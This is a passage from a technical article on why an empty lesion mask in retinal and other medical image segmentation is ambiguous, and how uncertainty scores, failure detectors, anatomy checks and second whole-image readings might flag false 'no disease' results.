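| 3 | 0.34 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| 4 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
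| 5 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Counting pairs of empty masks as 0 would flag every healthy eye that all five networks handled correctly. Leaving them out would give those eyes no score. Five empty masks are the same whether the eye is healthy or diseased, so no scoring convention can separate the two.

How much this matters depends on how often all the networks miss the same lesion. Suppose an eye has one microaneurysm and each of the five networks finds it with probability 0.405. If the networks' misses are independent, all five miss it in 0.595⁵, or 7.5%, of such eyes. But the networks process the same photograph and were usually trained on the same image collections, so they may miss the same lesions. Suppose instead that half of these eyes have a lesion too faint for any of the networks to find, and each network finds the lesion in the other half with probability 0.81. Each network's sensitivity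 is still 0.405, but all five miss the lesion in about 50% of the eyes.

False marks cause the opposite problem. If five networks each mark something in 10% of healthy eyes, independently of one another, at least one network will mark something in 41% of healthy eyes. A clinic that flagged every disagreement would then need a person to review about two in five healthy eyes.

### Tests of agreement between networks

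The best evidence for pairwise Dice comes from *Comparative Benchmarking of Failure Detection Methods in Medical Image Segmentation* (Zenk, Zimmerer and colleagues, 2024), which tested it on five collections of 3D scans and one of 2D brain images. Most of the test sets included scans from other hospitals, scanners or patient groups.

The team measured how well each score puts good segmentations ahead of bad ones. They accepted the test scans one at a time, from most to least certain, and after each one recorded the average error (1 minus the Dice score) of all the scans accepted so far. The final figure is the average of these values. If three scans have errors of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, accepting them in this order gives averages of 0.1, 0.15 and 0.4, and a final figure of 0.22. A random order would give 0.4 on average. The table shows the final figures for the 3D collections, and lower is better.

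| Score | Brain tumour | Kidney tumour | Covid-19 lesions | Heart | Prostate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network, average entropy | 0.201 | 0.161 | 0.365 | 0.148 | 0.273 |
| Ensemble, average entropy | 0.166 | 0.143 | 0.331 | 0.138 | 0.234 |
| Ensemble, least certain patch | 0.140 | 0.133 | 0.353 | 0.133 | 0.233 |
| Dropout sampling, pairwise Dice | 0.113 | 0.089 | 0.251 | 0.128 | 0.248 |
| Ensemble, pairwise Dice | 0.105 | 0.084 | 0.240 | 0.118 | 0.230 |

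Pairwise Dice from an ensemble was best at detecting failures on every collection. Part of its advantage over a single network comes from the ensemble's better segmentations, but it also beat the ensemble's average entropy. With a single network, average entropy was clearly better than a random order only for the heart and the prostate. The Mahalanobis distance was usually the best method for recognising unfamiliar scans, but it was not among the best at detecting failures.

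Covid-19 lesions are the closest of these structures to retinal lesions, and they had the highest remaining error, at 0.240. Zenk and colleagues suspect that some of this error arose because annotators at different institutions outlined the lesions differently. In one kidney scan, the networks segmented the same masses outside the kidneys and the same additional kidney, so the pairwise Dice score did not reveal the failure. The score also does not reveal a false empty that all the networks produce.

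Agreement between networks also worked well on scans from routine care. In *A Real-World Evaluation of Failure Detection for Liver CT Segmentation*, Bennett, Woodland and colleagues (2026) tested a liver segmentation system that combines five networks and was already in use at a cancer centre in Houston. They ran it on 400 scans from the centre's database and 100 from nearly 70 other sites in seven countries. Three readers judged the results by majority vote, and the 18 of 500 segmentations that they found needed major editing were counted as failures.

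The team also introduced the pairwise surface Dice score, which measures how much of the masks' surfaces lies within 2 millimetres of each other. Ordinary Dice can stay high when a large organ's outline is wrong in one place, because most of the volume still overlaps. The false alarm counts below are approximate and calculated from the published rates.

| Score | Failures found (of 18) | False alarms (of 482 good segmentations) |
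|---|---|---|
| Probability of the chosen class | 9 | 123 |
| Average uncertainty of the ensemble | 15 | 187 |
| Pairwise Dice | 16 | 112 |
| Pairwise surface Dice | 18 | 68 |

Pairwise surface Dice flagged all 18 failures, a sensitivity of 1.00, and about one in five of the scans it flagged was a failure. The published confidence interval for this sensitivity, 1.00 to 1.00, is too narrow. The team computed it by resampling the test scans, which always gives this interval when the score has missed no failures. A score with a true sensitivity of 85% would still flag all 18 failures about 5% of the time.

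A liver is always present, so an empty mask would be an obvious error. Bennett and colleagues also excluded non-diagnostic scans and scans that showed only part of the liver. The most common failure was an incomplete left lobe. The study therefore never tested whether the scores could distinguish a correct empty mask from a wrong one, and the team leaves tumours to future work.

The thresholds would not carry over to small lesions either. For the liver, scans were flagged when their ordinary pairwise Dice score fell below about 0.993. If one network marks all 13 pixels of a microaneurysm and another marks 12 of them, their Dice score is 0.96, so the liver threshold would flag almost every eye with a marked lesion. A clinic would choose a lower threshold for the retina, but an eye in which all the networks found nothing would pass at either threshold, because unanimous empty masks get a perfect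 score.

In *IMPACT-Seg*, Hémon, Boussot and colleagues (2026) counted how often a structure was missing altogether. Their system segments 126 anatomical structures, and they counted a structure as a failure if its Dice score was below 0.7. At each point of a scan, they measured the share of five networks that disagreed with the majority, then averaged this share over the region marked as the structure.

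On about 25,600 structures in CT and MRI scans, the score separated failures from successes with a value of 0.92 to 0.94, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A single network's entropy, averaged over the same region, reached only 0.60 to 0.83. Reviewing the most uncertain fifth of the structures would have found 75% of the failures in a version of the system that works mainly on 2D slices and 81% in a fully 3D version.

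These figures leave out structures that the system did not mark, 75 in the first version and 88 in the second. Hémon and colleagues called these "undetectable failures" because an unmarked structure has no region to average over. They made up only about 2% to 3% of all failures, but in a segment-then-classify pipeline every false empty is a failure of this kind. A program can flag a missing organ by comparing the marked organs with those the scan should show, but it cannot check for missing microaneurysms this way because a healthy retina has none.

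Only scores that depend on the marked region are unable to detect the missing structures. If two of the five networks had marked the structure, counting how many networks marked it anywhere in the scan would have shown that they disagreed.

### Looking for faint traces of a lesion

Scores based on the most suspicious spot in the whole image still work when the mask is empty. The simplest is the highest lesion probability of any pixel. Another is the highest average entropy of any small patch. For the million-pixel image above, these scores change far more than an average over the whole image. The patch in the table is 10 by 10 pixels and contains the entire lesion.

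| Score | Without the lesion | With the lesion | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average entropy of the image | 0.01141 bits | 0.01146 bits | 1.004 |
| Sum of all lesion probabilities | 1,000 | 1,020 | 1.02 |
| Highest average entropy of a patch | 0.011 bits | 0.49 bits | 43 |
| Highest lesion probability | 0.001 | 0.4 | 400 |

Real backgrounds are less even than this one. Vessel crossings, dust on the lens and reflections can all raise the probability at a healthy spot, and a large image has many pixels where this can happen. If one healthy pixel in a million reaches 0.4, and such pixels occur independently, 63% of healthy images of this size will contain at least one. The patch average is less sensitive to single pixels, but it also weakens the signal from a lesion that covers only a few pixels.

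A clinic could use the highest probability by setting a second threshold $u_j$ below the mask threshold $t_j$ for each lesion type $j$. When the mask is empty, the pipeline withholds the result if

$$u_j < \max_i p_{i,j} \le t_j \quad \text{for at least one lesion type } j,$$

and reports "no disease" otherwise. Lowering the mask threshold itself would catch the same lesions but would also add every false mark to the lesion list. With two thresholds, a doubtful pixel only leads to a review. This could help when a new camera lowers all the scores, as happened with the network that ranked diseased eyes above healthy ones but detected only 5 of 29. It helps less if the mask threshold is already very low. Uddin and colleagues mark microaneurysms from a probability of 0.01, which leaves little room for a second threshold.

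An imperfect second threshold can still be useful. After the image check in the invented clinic, 131 false empties and about 5,506 true empties from familiar images remain. Suppose the second threshold flags half of the false empties and 10% of the true ones. A person then reviews about 617 images and finds 66 diseased eyes, compared with about 14 in 617 images chosen at random. The other 65 diseased eyes still get the result "no disease". Laser scars could be among the missed signs, because a network with no output for scars has no scar probability to compare with a threshold.

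It is less clear whether real networks leave such traces. In *Improving PET/CT-Based Whole-Body Lesion Segmentation Using Prediction Uncertainty-Augmented Models*, Biswas, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied combined PET and CT scans of cancer patients. PET shows where a radioactive tracer collects in the body. They trained several copies of the same network with different random starting values and measured how much their predictions differed at each point.

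Disagreement was higher at misclassified points than at correct ones. It was consistently high for false marks but varied more at lesion points that the network missed. Biswas and colleagues conclude that uncertainty is more reliable for telling false marks from real ones than for telling missed lesions from healthy tissue. An empty mask has no marks to check, so only the ability to tell missed lesions from healthy tissue matters there.

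The map of disagreement helped a further network find more of the lesions. When the team added it as a third input alongside the PET and CT images, the missed lesion volume fell from 13.6 to 9.3, but the falsely marked volume rose from 2.0 to 4.8. Using the ensemble instead of a single network had lowered the missed volume only from 13.9 to 13.6. The map may have shown where lesions were missing, or the extra input may simply have led the new network to mark more tissue everywhere. Some of the missed volume is probably also at the edges of lesions that the network had found, where networks often disagree. The result is therefore only weak evidence that a completely missed lesion shows up in the map.

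### A test for whether any tumour exists

*R²-Seg* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses the highest probability in a test for whether an image shows any tumour. The test is meant to remove false positives from BiomedParse, a general-purpose network that segments whatever a text prompt names and rarely returns an empty mask. In MRI scans of unfamiliar tumour types, BiomedParse marked something in nearly every tumour-free slice.

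The test declares a slice tumour-free if any of these conditions holds:

- The highest tumour probability anywhere is below 0.45.
- The share of positive pixels in the region around the organ is too small.
- The probabilities inside and outside the organ are too similar.

If a slice passes, further filters remove marks that are small, improbable or outside the organ. The full system also uses a statistical test to remove marks whose pixels look like normal tissue.

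Half of the test slices contained a tumour, so if an empty mask carried no information, the probability of a tumour would stay at 50%. The published sensitivities and specificities give the actual probabilities.

| Tumour | Tumour slices left empty, filters only | Tumour-free slices left empty, filters only | Share of empty masks with a tumour, filters only | The same share, full system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
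| Prostate | 8% | 30% | 20% | 38% |
| Uterus | 32% | 48% | 40% | 49% |
| Breast | 40% | 54% | 42% | 45% |
| Cervix | 50% | 51% | 50% | 53% |
| Bladder | 46% | 42% | 52% | 55% |

With the filters alone, an empty mask was useful evidence against a prostate tumour, weaker evidence against a uterine or breast tumour, and no evidence against a cervical or bladder tumour. The full system produced empty masks for more of the tumour-free slices but also for more of the slices with tumours, and an empty mask became less informative for every tumour type. For the bladder, it produced empty masks more often for slices with a tumour than for slices without one.

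This evaluation is hard because the tumours were unfamiliar to the network, and the results don't isolate the effect of the highest probability. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that the system may reject real tumours and miss early signs of disease. Still, the results show that a test can produce many more correct empty masks without making an empty mask a reliable sign of health.

The 0/0 problem also affects how the team measured accuracy. They count the Dice score as 1 when the system's mask and the expert's mask are both empty. This is more defensible than scoring two empty network masks as 1, because the expert's mask establishes that no tumour is present. But because half the slices have no tumour, a program that always returned an empty mask would average 0.5. The full system did worse than that by this measure, averaging between 0.297 and 0.465 on the five tumour types.

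### Detectors trained to recognise failures

A separate network can also learn to recognise failed segmentations. Zenk and colleagues trained one to predict the Dice score from an image and its mask. Applied to the ensemble's output, it performed almost as well as pairwise Dice for brain tumours (0.110 on the measure described above) and kidney tumours (0.091). It did much worse for Covid-19 lesions (0.298) and the prostate (0.302), possibly because the test scans were unfamiliar and, for the prostate, because the training set had only 26 scans.

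Several designs of this kind need changes before they can handle an empty mask. The network that predicts the Dice score works on the part of the image around the marked region, and an empty mask has no marked region. A simpler detector in the same study uses five measurements: the average confidence in the marked region, at its boundary and in the background, and the size and number of the marked regions. An empty mask has no region or boundary to average over, and its size and number are zero. That leaves only the average confidence in the background, which a small lesion barely changes.

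Zenk and colleagues also describe a method that trains a second segmentation network on the new image and its predicted mask, then tests it on reference images with known masks. If the predicted mask is empty, the second network learns to mark nothing and does badly on every reference image that contains a lesion. The method would therefore report a failure for both healthy and diseased patients. Another approach generates an artificial image from the mask and compares it with the original. This could work for empty masks in principle, because an image generated from an empty mask should show healthy tissue, so a missed lesion would appear as a difference.

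Detectors that read the segmentation network's internal features don't need the mask at all. Ma, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Medical AI Encodes a "Feeling of Error"*, use sparse autoencoders for this, as CAPS does. Their method has three steps:

1. Record the features at six layers of the segmentation network, from early to late.
2. Use a separate autoencoder for each layer to turn the features into concept strengths.
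3. Train a classifier, typically a set of decision trees, to predict failure from the strengths at all six layers.

On prostate scans, failed segmentations had fewer and weaker active concepts than successful ones. A concept that the team had matched to tumours was strongly active in one successful case and barely active in a failed one. For prostate, pancreatic and brain cancer, the paper reports better failure detection than methods based on the network's output.

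Ma and colleagues define a failure as a segmentation whose Dice score is at or below a chosen limit. A completely missed tumour has a Dice score of 0, so it counts as a failure. The detector doesn't need a marked region, so it can give these cases a score too. But a result that pools complete misses with poorly drawn outlines doesn't show how well the detector recognises complete misses.

Healthy patients are especially difficult for this detector. A weak tumour concept is a warning sign in a patient known to have a tumour, but it is also expected in a healthy patient. A classifier trained mainly on patients with cancer could therefore flag healthy patients as failures. To avoid this, its training data would need both correct empty masks from healthy patients and incorrect ones from patients with disease.

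The paper's method for correcting failures can't restore a missed lesion, because it only removes parts of the mask that the classifier marks as likely to be wrong. If the detector flags an image with an empty mask, a person still has to look for the lesion.

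## Asking for positive evidence that the eye is healthy

The fourth option is to report a healthy eye only if the system has found evidence of health, such as normal anatomy or a second model that grades the whole photograph and also detects no disease. Quality checks and uncertainty scores, by contrast, are used to detect signs of failure, and the pipeline still reports "no disease" if none are detected.

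### Finding the disc, the fovea and the vessels

Every eye, healthy or diseased, has an optic disc (where the optic nerve leaves the eye), a fovea (the centre of sharpest vision) and a tree of blood vessels. A pipeline can segment these structures along with any lesions. If it finds the structures but no lesions, it reports "no disease". If it finds neither, the photograph or the segmentation has probably failed, and the pipeline withholds the result.

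The first of these conclusions is much safer than the second because anatomy is large. The optic disc is hundreds of pixels wide in a full-size photograph, and a microaneurysm is a few pixels wide. The earlier blur formula gives the contrast that a round spot keeps. A vessel is a line, so blur spreads it in one direction only, and it keeps the fraction

$$\frac{\sigma_l}{\sqrt{\sigma_l^2+\sigma_b^2}}.$$

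| Structure | Blur of 1 pixel | Blur of 3 pixels | Blur of 10 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microaneurysm ($\sigma_l$ = 1) | 50% | 10% | 1% |
| Thin vessel ($\sigma_l$ = 1) | 71% | 32% | 10% |
| Large vessel ($\sigma_l$ = 4) | 97% | 80% | 37% |
| Optic disc ($\sigma_l$ = 50) | 100% | 99.6% | 96% |

A blur that removes 90% of a microaneurysm's contrast barely affects the optic disc. Even a vessel as thin as the microaneurysm keeps three times as much contrast. The thinnest vessels are therefore the most useful anatomy to look for, although they can also remain visible after the microaneurysms have faded.

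The example of the invented clinic shows how unequal the two conclusions are. Suppose the program finds the anatomy in 99% of familiar images and 60% of unfamiliar ones, whether or not the eye is diseased.

| | Empty sets | From diseased eyes | Share with disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 6,634 | 306 | 4.6% |
| Anatomy found | 6,295 | 237 | 3.8% |
| Anatomy missing | 339 | 69 | 20% |

Failing to find the anatomy raises the probability of disease more than fourfold, while finding it lowers the probability by less than one percentage point. In this example, a person reviews only 339 images and finds 69 diseased eyes, but the check misses the other 237 of the 306 false empties.

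The check also depends on the program that detects the anatomy. Desbiens, Trivedi and colleagues (2021), in *Retinal Microvasculature as Biomarker for Diabetes and Cardiovascular Diseases*, first segmented vessels with conventional image processing. This method found only part of the vessel tree, or none of it, in about a third of their 6,988 photographs because of poor image quality, uneven brightness and lens artefacts. Ophthalmologists had nonetheless graded all of these photographs. A clinic that required a complete vessel map from this program would have withheld results for about 2,300 gradable images.

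The team then trained a neural network on 150 photographs that the older program had segmented correctly, and the network found more of the vessels than its predecessor. This improvement has a drawback for an anatomy check, because the better a program copes with poor photographs, the less we can infer from its success about whether a microaneurysm would still be visible.

A program can also find anatomy that isn't there. Uddin and colleagues report that a vessel network trained without a mask of the visible retina traces the bright rim of the photograph as a vessel. The rim is visible even when the retina is blurred, so an unreadable photograph could pass the check. Uddin and colleagues avoided the error by computing the training measure only inside the visible retina. Similarly, a disc network trained only on photographs that contain a disc might mark one in every image.

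Anatomy isn't independent of disease either. Desbiens and colleagues trained a classifier on the vessel maps alone, and it separated eyes with moderate or worse retinopathy from the rest with 93.8% accuracy, compared with 98.1% for the full photographs. Some of this may come from haemorrhages that the network had marked as vessels, since the team had to clean false marks out of the maps. If the result holds up, a clinic could check whether the vessels look normal, not only whether they are visible, and review any eye with abnormal vessels but no marked lesions. But the classifier put healthy eyes and eyes with mild retinopathy in the same class, so the result doesn't show whether vessel maps can reveal mild cases, which are the most likely source of false empties.

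### A second reading of the whole photograph

In the second form, a separate model grades the photograph without using the lesion list. If the list is empty and the second model also finds no disease, the system reports a healthy eye. If the list and the second model disagree, a person looks at the photograph.

A second reading can catch disease whose signs are not among the lesion types being segmented. In *DR|GRADUATE*, Araújo, Aresta and colleagues (2019) trained a network on about 35,000 photographs labelled only with a grade. The network learned to associate laser-treatment scars with proliferative retinopathy because the training labels made the same association. Araújo and colleagues regard this as a fault in the labels, since a treated eye may have no active signs of that stage. The association would still be useful when segmentation finds no lesions, because DR|GRADUATE would probably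 flag an eye whose only abnormalities are laser scars.

The second reading is less helpful when the photograph is poor, for reasons that lie in how the network computes a grade:

1. It divides the photograph into overlapping patches and gives each one a number for the grade that its contents would support.
2. It takes the highest number in the photograph, $\hat y$.
3. It also estimates a variance $\sigma^2$, which should be larger for difficult photographs.
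4. It gives each grade $c$ a probability proportional to $\exp\!\big(-(c-\hat y)^2/2\sigma^2\big)$ and returns the most probable grade.

DR|GRADUATE assigns grade 0 if no patch scores above 0.5, so it treats an image with no findings as healthy, just as a segment-then-classify pipeline does. Araújo and colleagues observed that, for partly obscured photographs, the network returned a disease grade if it detected lesions in the readable part and "healthy" if it detected none.

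The second model returned "healthy" for the obscured photograph, but with high uncertainty. If the highest patch scores 0.2, a variance of 0.05 gives grade 0 a probability of 99.8%, and a variance of 1 gives it 51%. The grade is 0 in both cases. A clinic that compares only the grades would see the two systems agree, so it also needs to check the second model's uncertainty.

Some evidence suggests that this uncertainty is higher when image quality is worse. In one collection, it averaged 0.75 for poor photographs and 0.30 for good ones, and two other collections showed the same pattern. It also tended to rise as the team blurred images more. Lowering the contrast had no clear effect, probably because the training had included changes in brightness and contrast. A dim photograph could therefore hide a microaneurysm without raising the uncertainty.

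DR|GRADUATE can miss mild disease even in good photographs. On the largest test set, it graded 35% of eyes with mild retinopathy as healthy, compared with 11% of moderate cases and 2% of severe ones. Araújo and colleagues say that missing a single microaneurysm can cause this error. The network also graded 19% of healthy eyes as diseased on that test set and 46% on another, where dust on the camera lens accounted for some of the false findings. If a person reviewed every eye that had an empty lesion set but a diseased grade, they would therefore review between about a fifth and almost half of the healthy eyes with empty lesion sets.

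### PARAGraph's image-level node

Designers can also build the second reading into the grading system. In PARAGraph, Zhang and colleagues use the whole photograph in two places. A neural network summarises the image as a list of numbers, and one node of the lesion graph holds a version of this summary. The same summary also goes to a separate branch that computes its own scores for the five grades. The system adds the two sets of scores,

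$$\ell = \ell^{\text{graph}} + \ell^{\text{image}},$$

and chooses the grade with the highest total.

The paper gives no special rule for an image without lesions, but the disc node, the image-level node and the separate branch remain, so finding no lesions doesn't force the grade to 0. Two photographs without marked lesions can therefore get different grades.

PARAGraph doesn't use the disc as a sign that the photograph is readable, though. Each node has a confidence value that controls how strongly it influences its neighbours. The image-level node always has a confidence of 1, but the disc node takes its confidence from the lesion types. With no lesions, the program must use some default for the disc node, however clearly the disc appears.

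Zhang and colleagues tested the design by deleting growing shares of the segmented lesions. Agreement with the true grades fell from 0.887 to 0.595 when they deleted all of them. The rest of the photograph still seems to contain enough information to grade the eye, since a version they trained without any lesion nodes reached 0.879, almost as good as the full system's 0.886.

A likely explanation is that most training photographs with an empty graph came from healthy eyes, so the graph part learned to favour grade 0 strongly when it received no lesions. Suppose the image branch scores grade 2 higher than grade 0 by 3 points, and the empty graph scores grade 0 higher by 5. The total favours grade 0 by 2 points, even though the image branch detected the disease. Adding the scores also hides this disagreement, but a clinic that kept them separate could have a person check the eye.

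The experiment removed lesions from the graph but left the photographs sharp. Blur would also degrade the image branch, and the team had excluded ungradable photographs from DDR, the collection used for this test. The figure of 0.595 may therefore be optimistic for cases where the segmentation fails because the photograph is poor.

### HierarchiRetina: deciding "healthy" before looking for lesions

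HierarchiRetina, which Uddin and colleagues published in October 2026, doesn't infer health from an empty lesion set at all. It is a cascade of three stages:

1. A screening network, the gate, processes the whole photograph and either reports grade 0 or passes the image on. Its training counted ungradable photographs as images to pass on.
2. Four networks segment the four common lesion types, and a fifth segments the vessels.
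3. A grading network receives the photograph and the masks. One output estimates whether the photograph is gradable, and another assigns a grade from 1 to 4.

The third stage cannot return grade 0, so an empty mask never turns into "no disease". Only the gate can make that decision. Of the 58,689 test photographs, it held back 39,535 as healthy, and 2,459 of these were diseased or ungradable. A "healthy" result lowered the probability that a photograph was diseased or ungradable from 28.7% to 6.2%.

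In cross-validation, the separate gradability output ranked an ungradable photograph as less gradable than a gradable one in 99.9% of pairs (an AUC of 0.999). The gate let through 345 of the 346 ungradable test photographs, and the gradability output flagged 331 of them. It also flagged 252 gradable photographs. Because fewer than 2% of the images were ungradable, even this low rate of false alarms meant that only 57% of its flags were correct.

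All 346 of these photographs came from DDR, the only one of the six collections that labels images as ungradable, so 345 out of 346 isn't a general rate for poor photographs. EyePACS supplied 91% of the test photographs and gives every one a severity grade, but the experts who rated a large sample of EyePACS for the EyeQ collection rejected 19% of it. If the test photographs are similar, about 10,000 of them are too poor to diagnose, though the number could be smaller because EyeQ's standard may be stricter than DDR's. The system called at most 171 photographs from outside DDR ungradable. The gate may also have learned from unreadable EyePACS photographs labelled "healthy", in which case it would return grade 0 for similar ones.

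Uddin and colleagues traced each of the 10,907 errors to the stage that caused it, which few studies of staged systems do.

| Source of the error | Images | Share of errors |
|---|---|---|
| Gate stopped a diseased or ungradable image as healthy | 2,459 | 22.5% |
| Gate passed on a healthy eye | 4,745 | 43.5% |
| Grading network returned the wrong result | 3,703 | 34.0% |

Two thirds of the errors arose at the gate, so even a perfect grading network would have removed only a third. Most of the grading errors were also small, with 88.7% of the wrong severity grades off by one level.

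Overall agreement is a poor guide for choosing the gate's threshold. A stricter gate would raise agreement with the true grades from 0.804 to 0.825, but it would also stop another 1,320 diseased eyes, nearly all mild or moderate. Agreement would improve because every healthy eye that passes the gate gets a wrong result, and a stricter gate lets far fewer of them through. Uddin and colleagues kept the original threshold, arguing that screening programmes probably care more about the missed cases.

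If the gate passes a photograph on and the segmentation then finds no lesions, the two results conflict. HierarchiRetina still has to give the eye a disease grade or label it ungradable, but a clinic could have a person look at it instead. This might catch some of the 4,745 healthy eyes, though it is unclear how many, because every photograph in the segmentation tests contained lesions. It wouldn't help the 2,459 eyes stopped at the gate, whose photographs never reach the segmentation.

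### When the whole image takes over the decision

PARAGraph and HierarchiRetina respond in opposite ways when their lesions disappear.

| System | Agreement with lesions | Agreement without lesions |
|---|---|---|
| PARAGraph | 0.887 | 0.595 |
| HierarchiRetina's grading network | 0.7726 | 0.7725 |

The rows come from different photographs, and the second test included no healthy eyes, so only the change within each row is meaningful. HierarchiRetina's grade withstands a complete segmentation failure because it hardly depends on the segmentation.

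Uddin and colleagues had not intended this. Their network multiplies the masks' contribution by a learned number, which starts at 0 so that poor masks can't disrupt early training. The number ended at about 0.01. They suspected that weight decay, a standard training rule that pulls learned numbers towards zero, had kept it small. They retrained one network with the number starting at 0.1 and exempt from weight decay. It stayed at 0.1, but removing the masks still changed the agreement by only 0.0002. Uddin and colleagues suggest that the network already gets the lesion information from the photograph.

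A whole-image route that solves the problem of the empty set can thus remove the reason for segmenting lesions in the first place, which was to let a doctor check the grade against them. Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, propose a way to measure how far this has gone. They call any route around the concepts a side channel. For each of $N$ images, they compare the normal prediction $y_n$ with the prediction $\bar y_n$ that the system makes when the side channel carries no information about that image:

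$$\text{SIS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[y_n = \bar y_n].$$

The score is the share of predictions that stay the same. Models trained only for accuracy had low scores, even on a task where the concepts contained all the information needed for the task. Penalizing reliance on the side channel during training raised the scores. In one test on photographs of faces, a model trained with the penalty gave much more weight to the concepts, and its accuracy was 84.75%, compared with 84.94% without the penalty.

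Such a penalty can do harm when the lesion set is empty. Without the side channel, every empty set gets the same answer, so a score of 100% on these images would mean that the system no longer distinguishes a healthy eye from a failed segmentation. A clinic needs the side channel for these images, though it has good reason to keep the channel's influence small for images with lesions.

One way to satisfy both aims is to let the second reading block a "no disease" result but never choose a grade. The lesions then still determine every disease grade, and an image goes to review if no lesions are found but the second reading disagrees that the eye is healthy. A single model could supply both readings. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes a network whose side channel is randomly switched off during training, so that designers can later turn it off and get a prediction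 from the concepts alone. A clinic could run the network with and without the side channel and compare the answers, although any flaw in the shared parts of the network would affect both.

### Leakage poisoning

A side channel can also make predictions worse on unfamiliar images. In *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when a person corrects the concepts in such a system. In a plain concept bottleneck, the corrections replace everything the second stage receives, so once a person has corrected every concept, the prediction is the same for a clean image and a noisy one. With a side channel, information from the noisy image still reaches the second stage after all the corrections. This information can differ from anything in the training data and spoil the prediction, which the paper calls leakage poisoning.

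A doctor might spot a microaneurysm that the network missed in a photograph from a new camera and add it to the lesion list. If the list is otherwise empty, a rule-based pipeline then changes the grade to mild. In a pipeline with a side channel, the photograph's unfamiliar colours could still lead to a different grade.

The paper's remedy, MixCEM, weakens the side channel when the concept predictions are uncertain. It represents each concept $i$ by a fixed part $\bar c_i$, which is the same for all images, and a part $r_i(x)$ computed from the image:

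$$c_i = \bar c_i + \big(1-H(p_i)\big)\, r_i(x).$$

Here $p_i$ is the predicted probability that the concept is present and $H$ is the entropy in bits. At a probability of 0.5, the entropy is 1 and the image-specific part becomes zero. At 0.01, the entropy is 0.08 and 92% of the image-specific part remains. During training, the method also switches off some image-specific parts at random so the system learns to work without them.

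Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues tested MixCEM on pictures of birds, animals, faces and everyday objects, to which they added noise, blur and other changes. After corrections to noisy images, MixCEM was more accurate than the other systems with side channels, by up to about 48% on one set of animal pictures. Without corrections, the gain was small. On bird pictures with a reduced set of concepts, MixCEM and an earlier system both scored about 74% on clean images. With noise in 5% of the pixels, MixCEM's accuracy fell to 29.7% and the earlier system's fell to 24.1%.

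The remedy may well fail for a false empty. It relies on unfamiliar images making the concept predictions uncertain, as the noisy bird images did. But blur can push a microaneurysm's probability close to zero, where the entropy is low, so MixCEM would leave the side channel almost fully open. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues also acknowledge that the method may fail when an expert can't recognise the concept in the altered image, as in an ungradable photograph. None of their tests used medical images.

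Correcting only some of the concepts can also make the grade wrong. Suppose a system adds the number of microaneurysm findings to a value from the side channel, and the side channel has learned to supply a 1 when the segmentation misses the lesion. The eye correctly gets grade 1. If a doctor then adds the missed microaneurysm, the system counts it twice and returns grade 2.

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) argues that models with side channels can still respond well to corrections, as long as the corrections leave the extra information intact and the information about each concept stays in the part of the model that represents it. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, prove that conditions of this kind aren't enough. They construct cases in which the side channel carries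 nearly all the information missing from the concepts and the information about each concept is where it should be, but correcting a concept can still increase the error by any amount. They reduce the problem by adding a training penalty whenever correcting one more concept makes the prediction worse. A doctor who corrects a few lesions in a system without such training can't assume that the new grade is better than the old one.

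### When both models miss the disease

A second reading helps only when it is right and the segmentation is wrong. Its published sensitivity overstates how often it will catch disease that the segmentation missed, because that figure covers all diseased eyes, and the ones with an empty lesion set are harder than average.

For a rough calculation, suppose the segmentation finds nothing in 59.5% of eyes with a single microaneurysm, as in the earlier example, and the second model misses 35% of all such eyes, DR|GRADUATE's rate for mild disease. If the misses are independent, both models miss 21% of these eyes, and the second model catches 65% of those the segmentation missed. If the second model misses only eyes that the segmentation also misses, both miss 35%, and the second model catches 41% of those the segmentation missed, although each model's sensitivity is unchanged.

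Results from Uddin and colleagues suggest that similar models miss many of the same images. When both passed on the same number of images, their group of seven screening networks missed 3,078 diseased or ungradable images, only 4% fewer than the 3,214 missed by the best single network with a 512-pixel input. Adding the group to the final 768-pixel network reduced misses only from 2,459 to 2,336.

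A second model is therefore most useful if it differs from the segmentation in ways that matter for small lesions. It could work at a higher resolution or be trained on other datasets with other labels. PARAGraph's whole-image network is a weak second check for small lesions because it uses images 512 pixels wide, while the lesion segmentation uses 1,024.

A second model, however different from the first, can't detect a lesion that the photograph doesn't show. If blur has erased a lone microaneurysm, the retina looks healthy in the image that both the segmentation network and the second model receive. Both can find the disc and the large vessels and return "no disease". A person reviewing the photograph may also miss the lesion, so the clinic needs a new photograph or a direct examination of the eye.

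## Whether published tests cover the ambiguous case

Clinics can't re-examine every patient whose segmentation shows no lesions, so they need a method for picking out the doubtful results. Which method looks best in published tests depends on what the researchers counted as a correct alarm and which images they used.

### Unfamiliar images or failed segmentations

Some researchers want an alarm when an image is unlike the training images, and others want one when the segmentation is wrong. The two criteria give different results when an unfamiliar image is segmented correctly or a familiar one is segmented incorrectly.

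| | Segmentation correct | Segmentation wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar image | Healthy eye, usual camera, empty mask | Eye with one microaneurysm, usual camera, empty mask |
| Unfamiliar image | Healthy eye, new camera, empty mask | Diseased eye, new camera, empty mask |

A detector of unfamiliar images should flag a healthy eye photographed with a new camera, and pass an image from the usual camera in which the segmentation missed a microaneurysm. A failure detector should pass the first image and flag the second.

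In real scans, segmentation failures don't always coincide with unfamiliar images. Zenk and colleagues drew their kidney-tumour test scans from the same collection as their training scans, and several segmentations still failed. In their other collections, the networks segmented some unfamiliar scans well.

Which method works best also depends on what it is meant to detect. In Zenk and colleagues' comparison, the Mahalanobis distance was usually best for unfamiliar scans and pairwise Dice for failures. But when the team defined failure by how closely the masks' surfaces matched instead of by overlap, the Mahalanobis distance was sometimes best for failures too on the Covid-19 scans.

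The invented clinic shows how much the two targets can differ. Suppose one detector flags every unfamiliar image and no familiar ones, while another flags 65% of the empty segmentations that missed a lesion and 8% of those that were correct, with the same rates for every camera.

| Empty sets flagged | Detector of unfamiliar images | Detector of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar images (700) | 700 | 152 |
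| Familiar images (5,934) | 0 | 553 |
| All images (6,634) | 700 | 705 |
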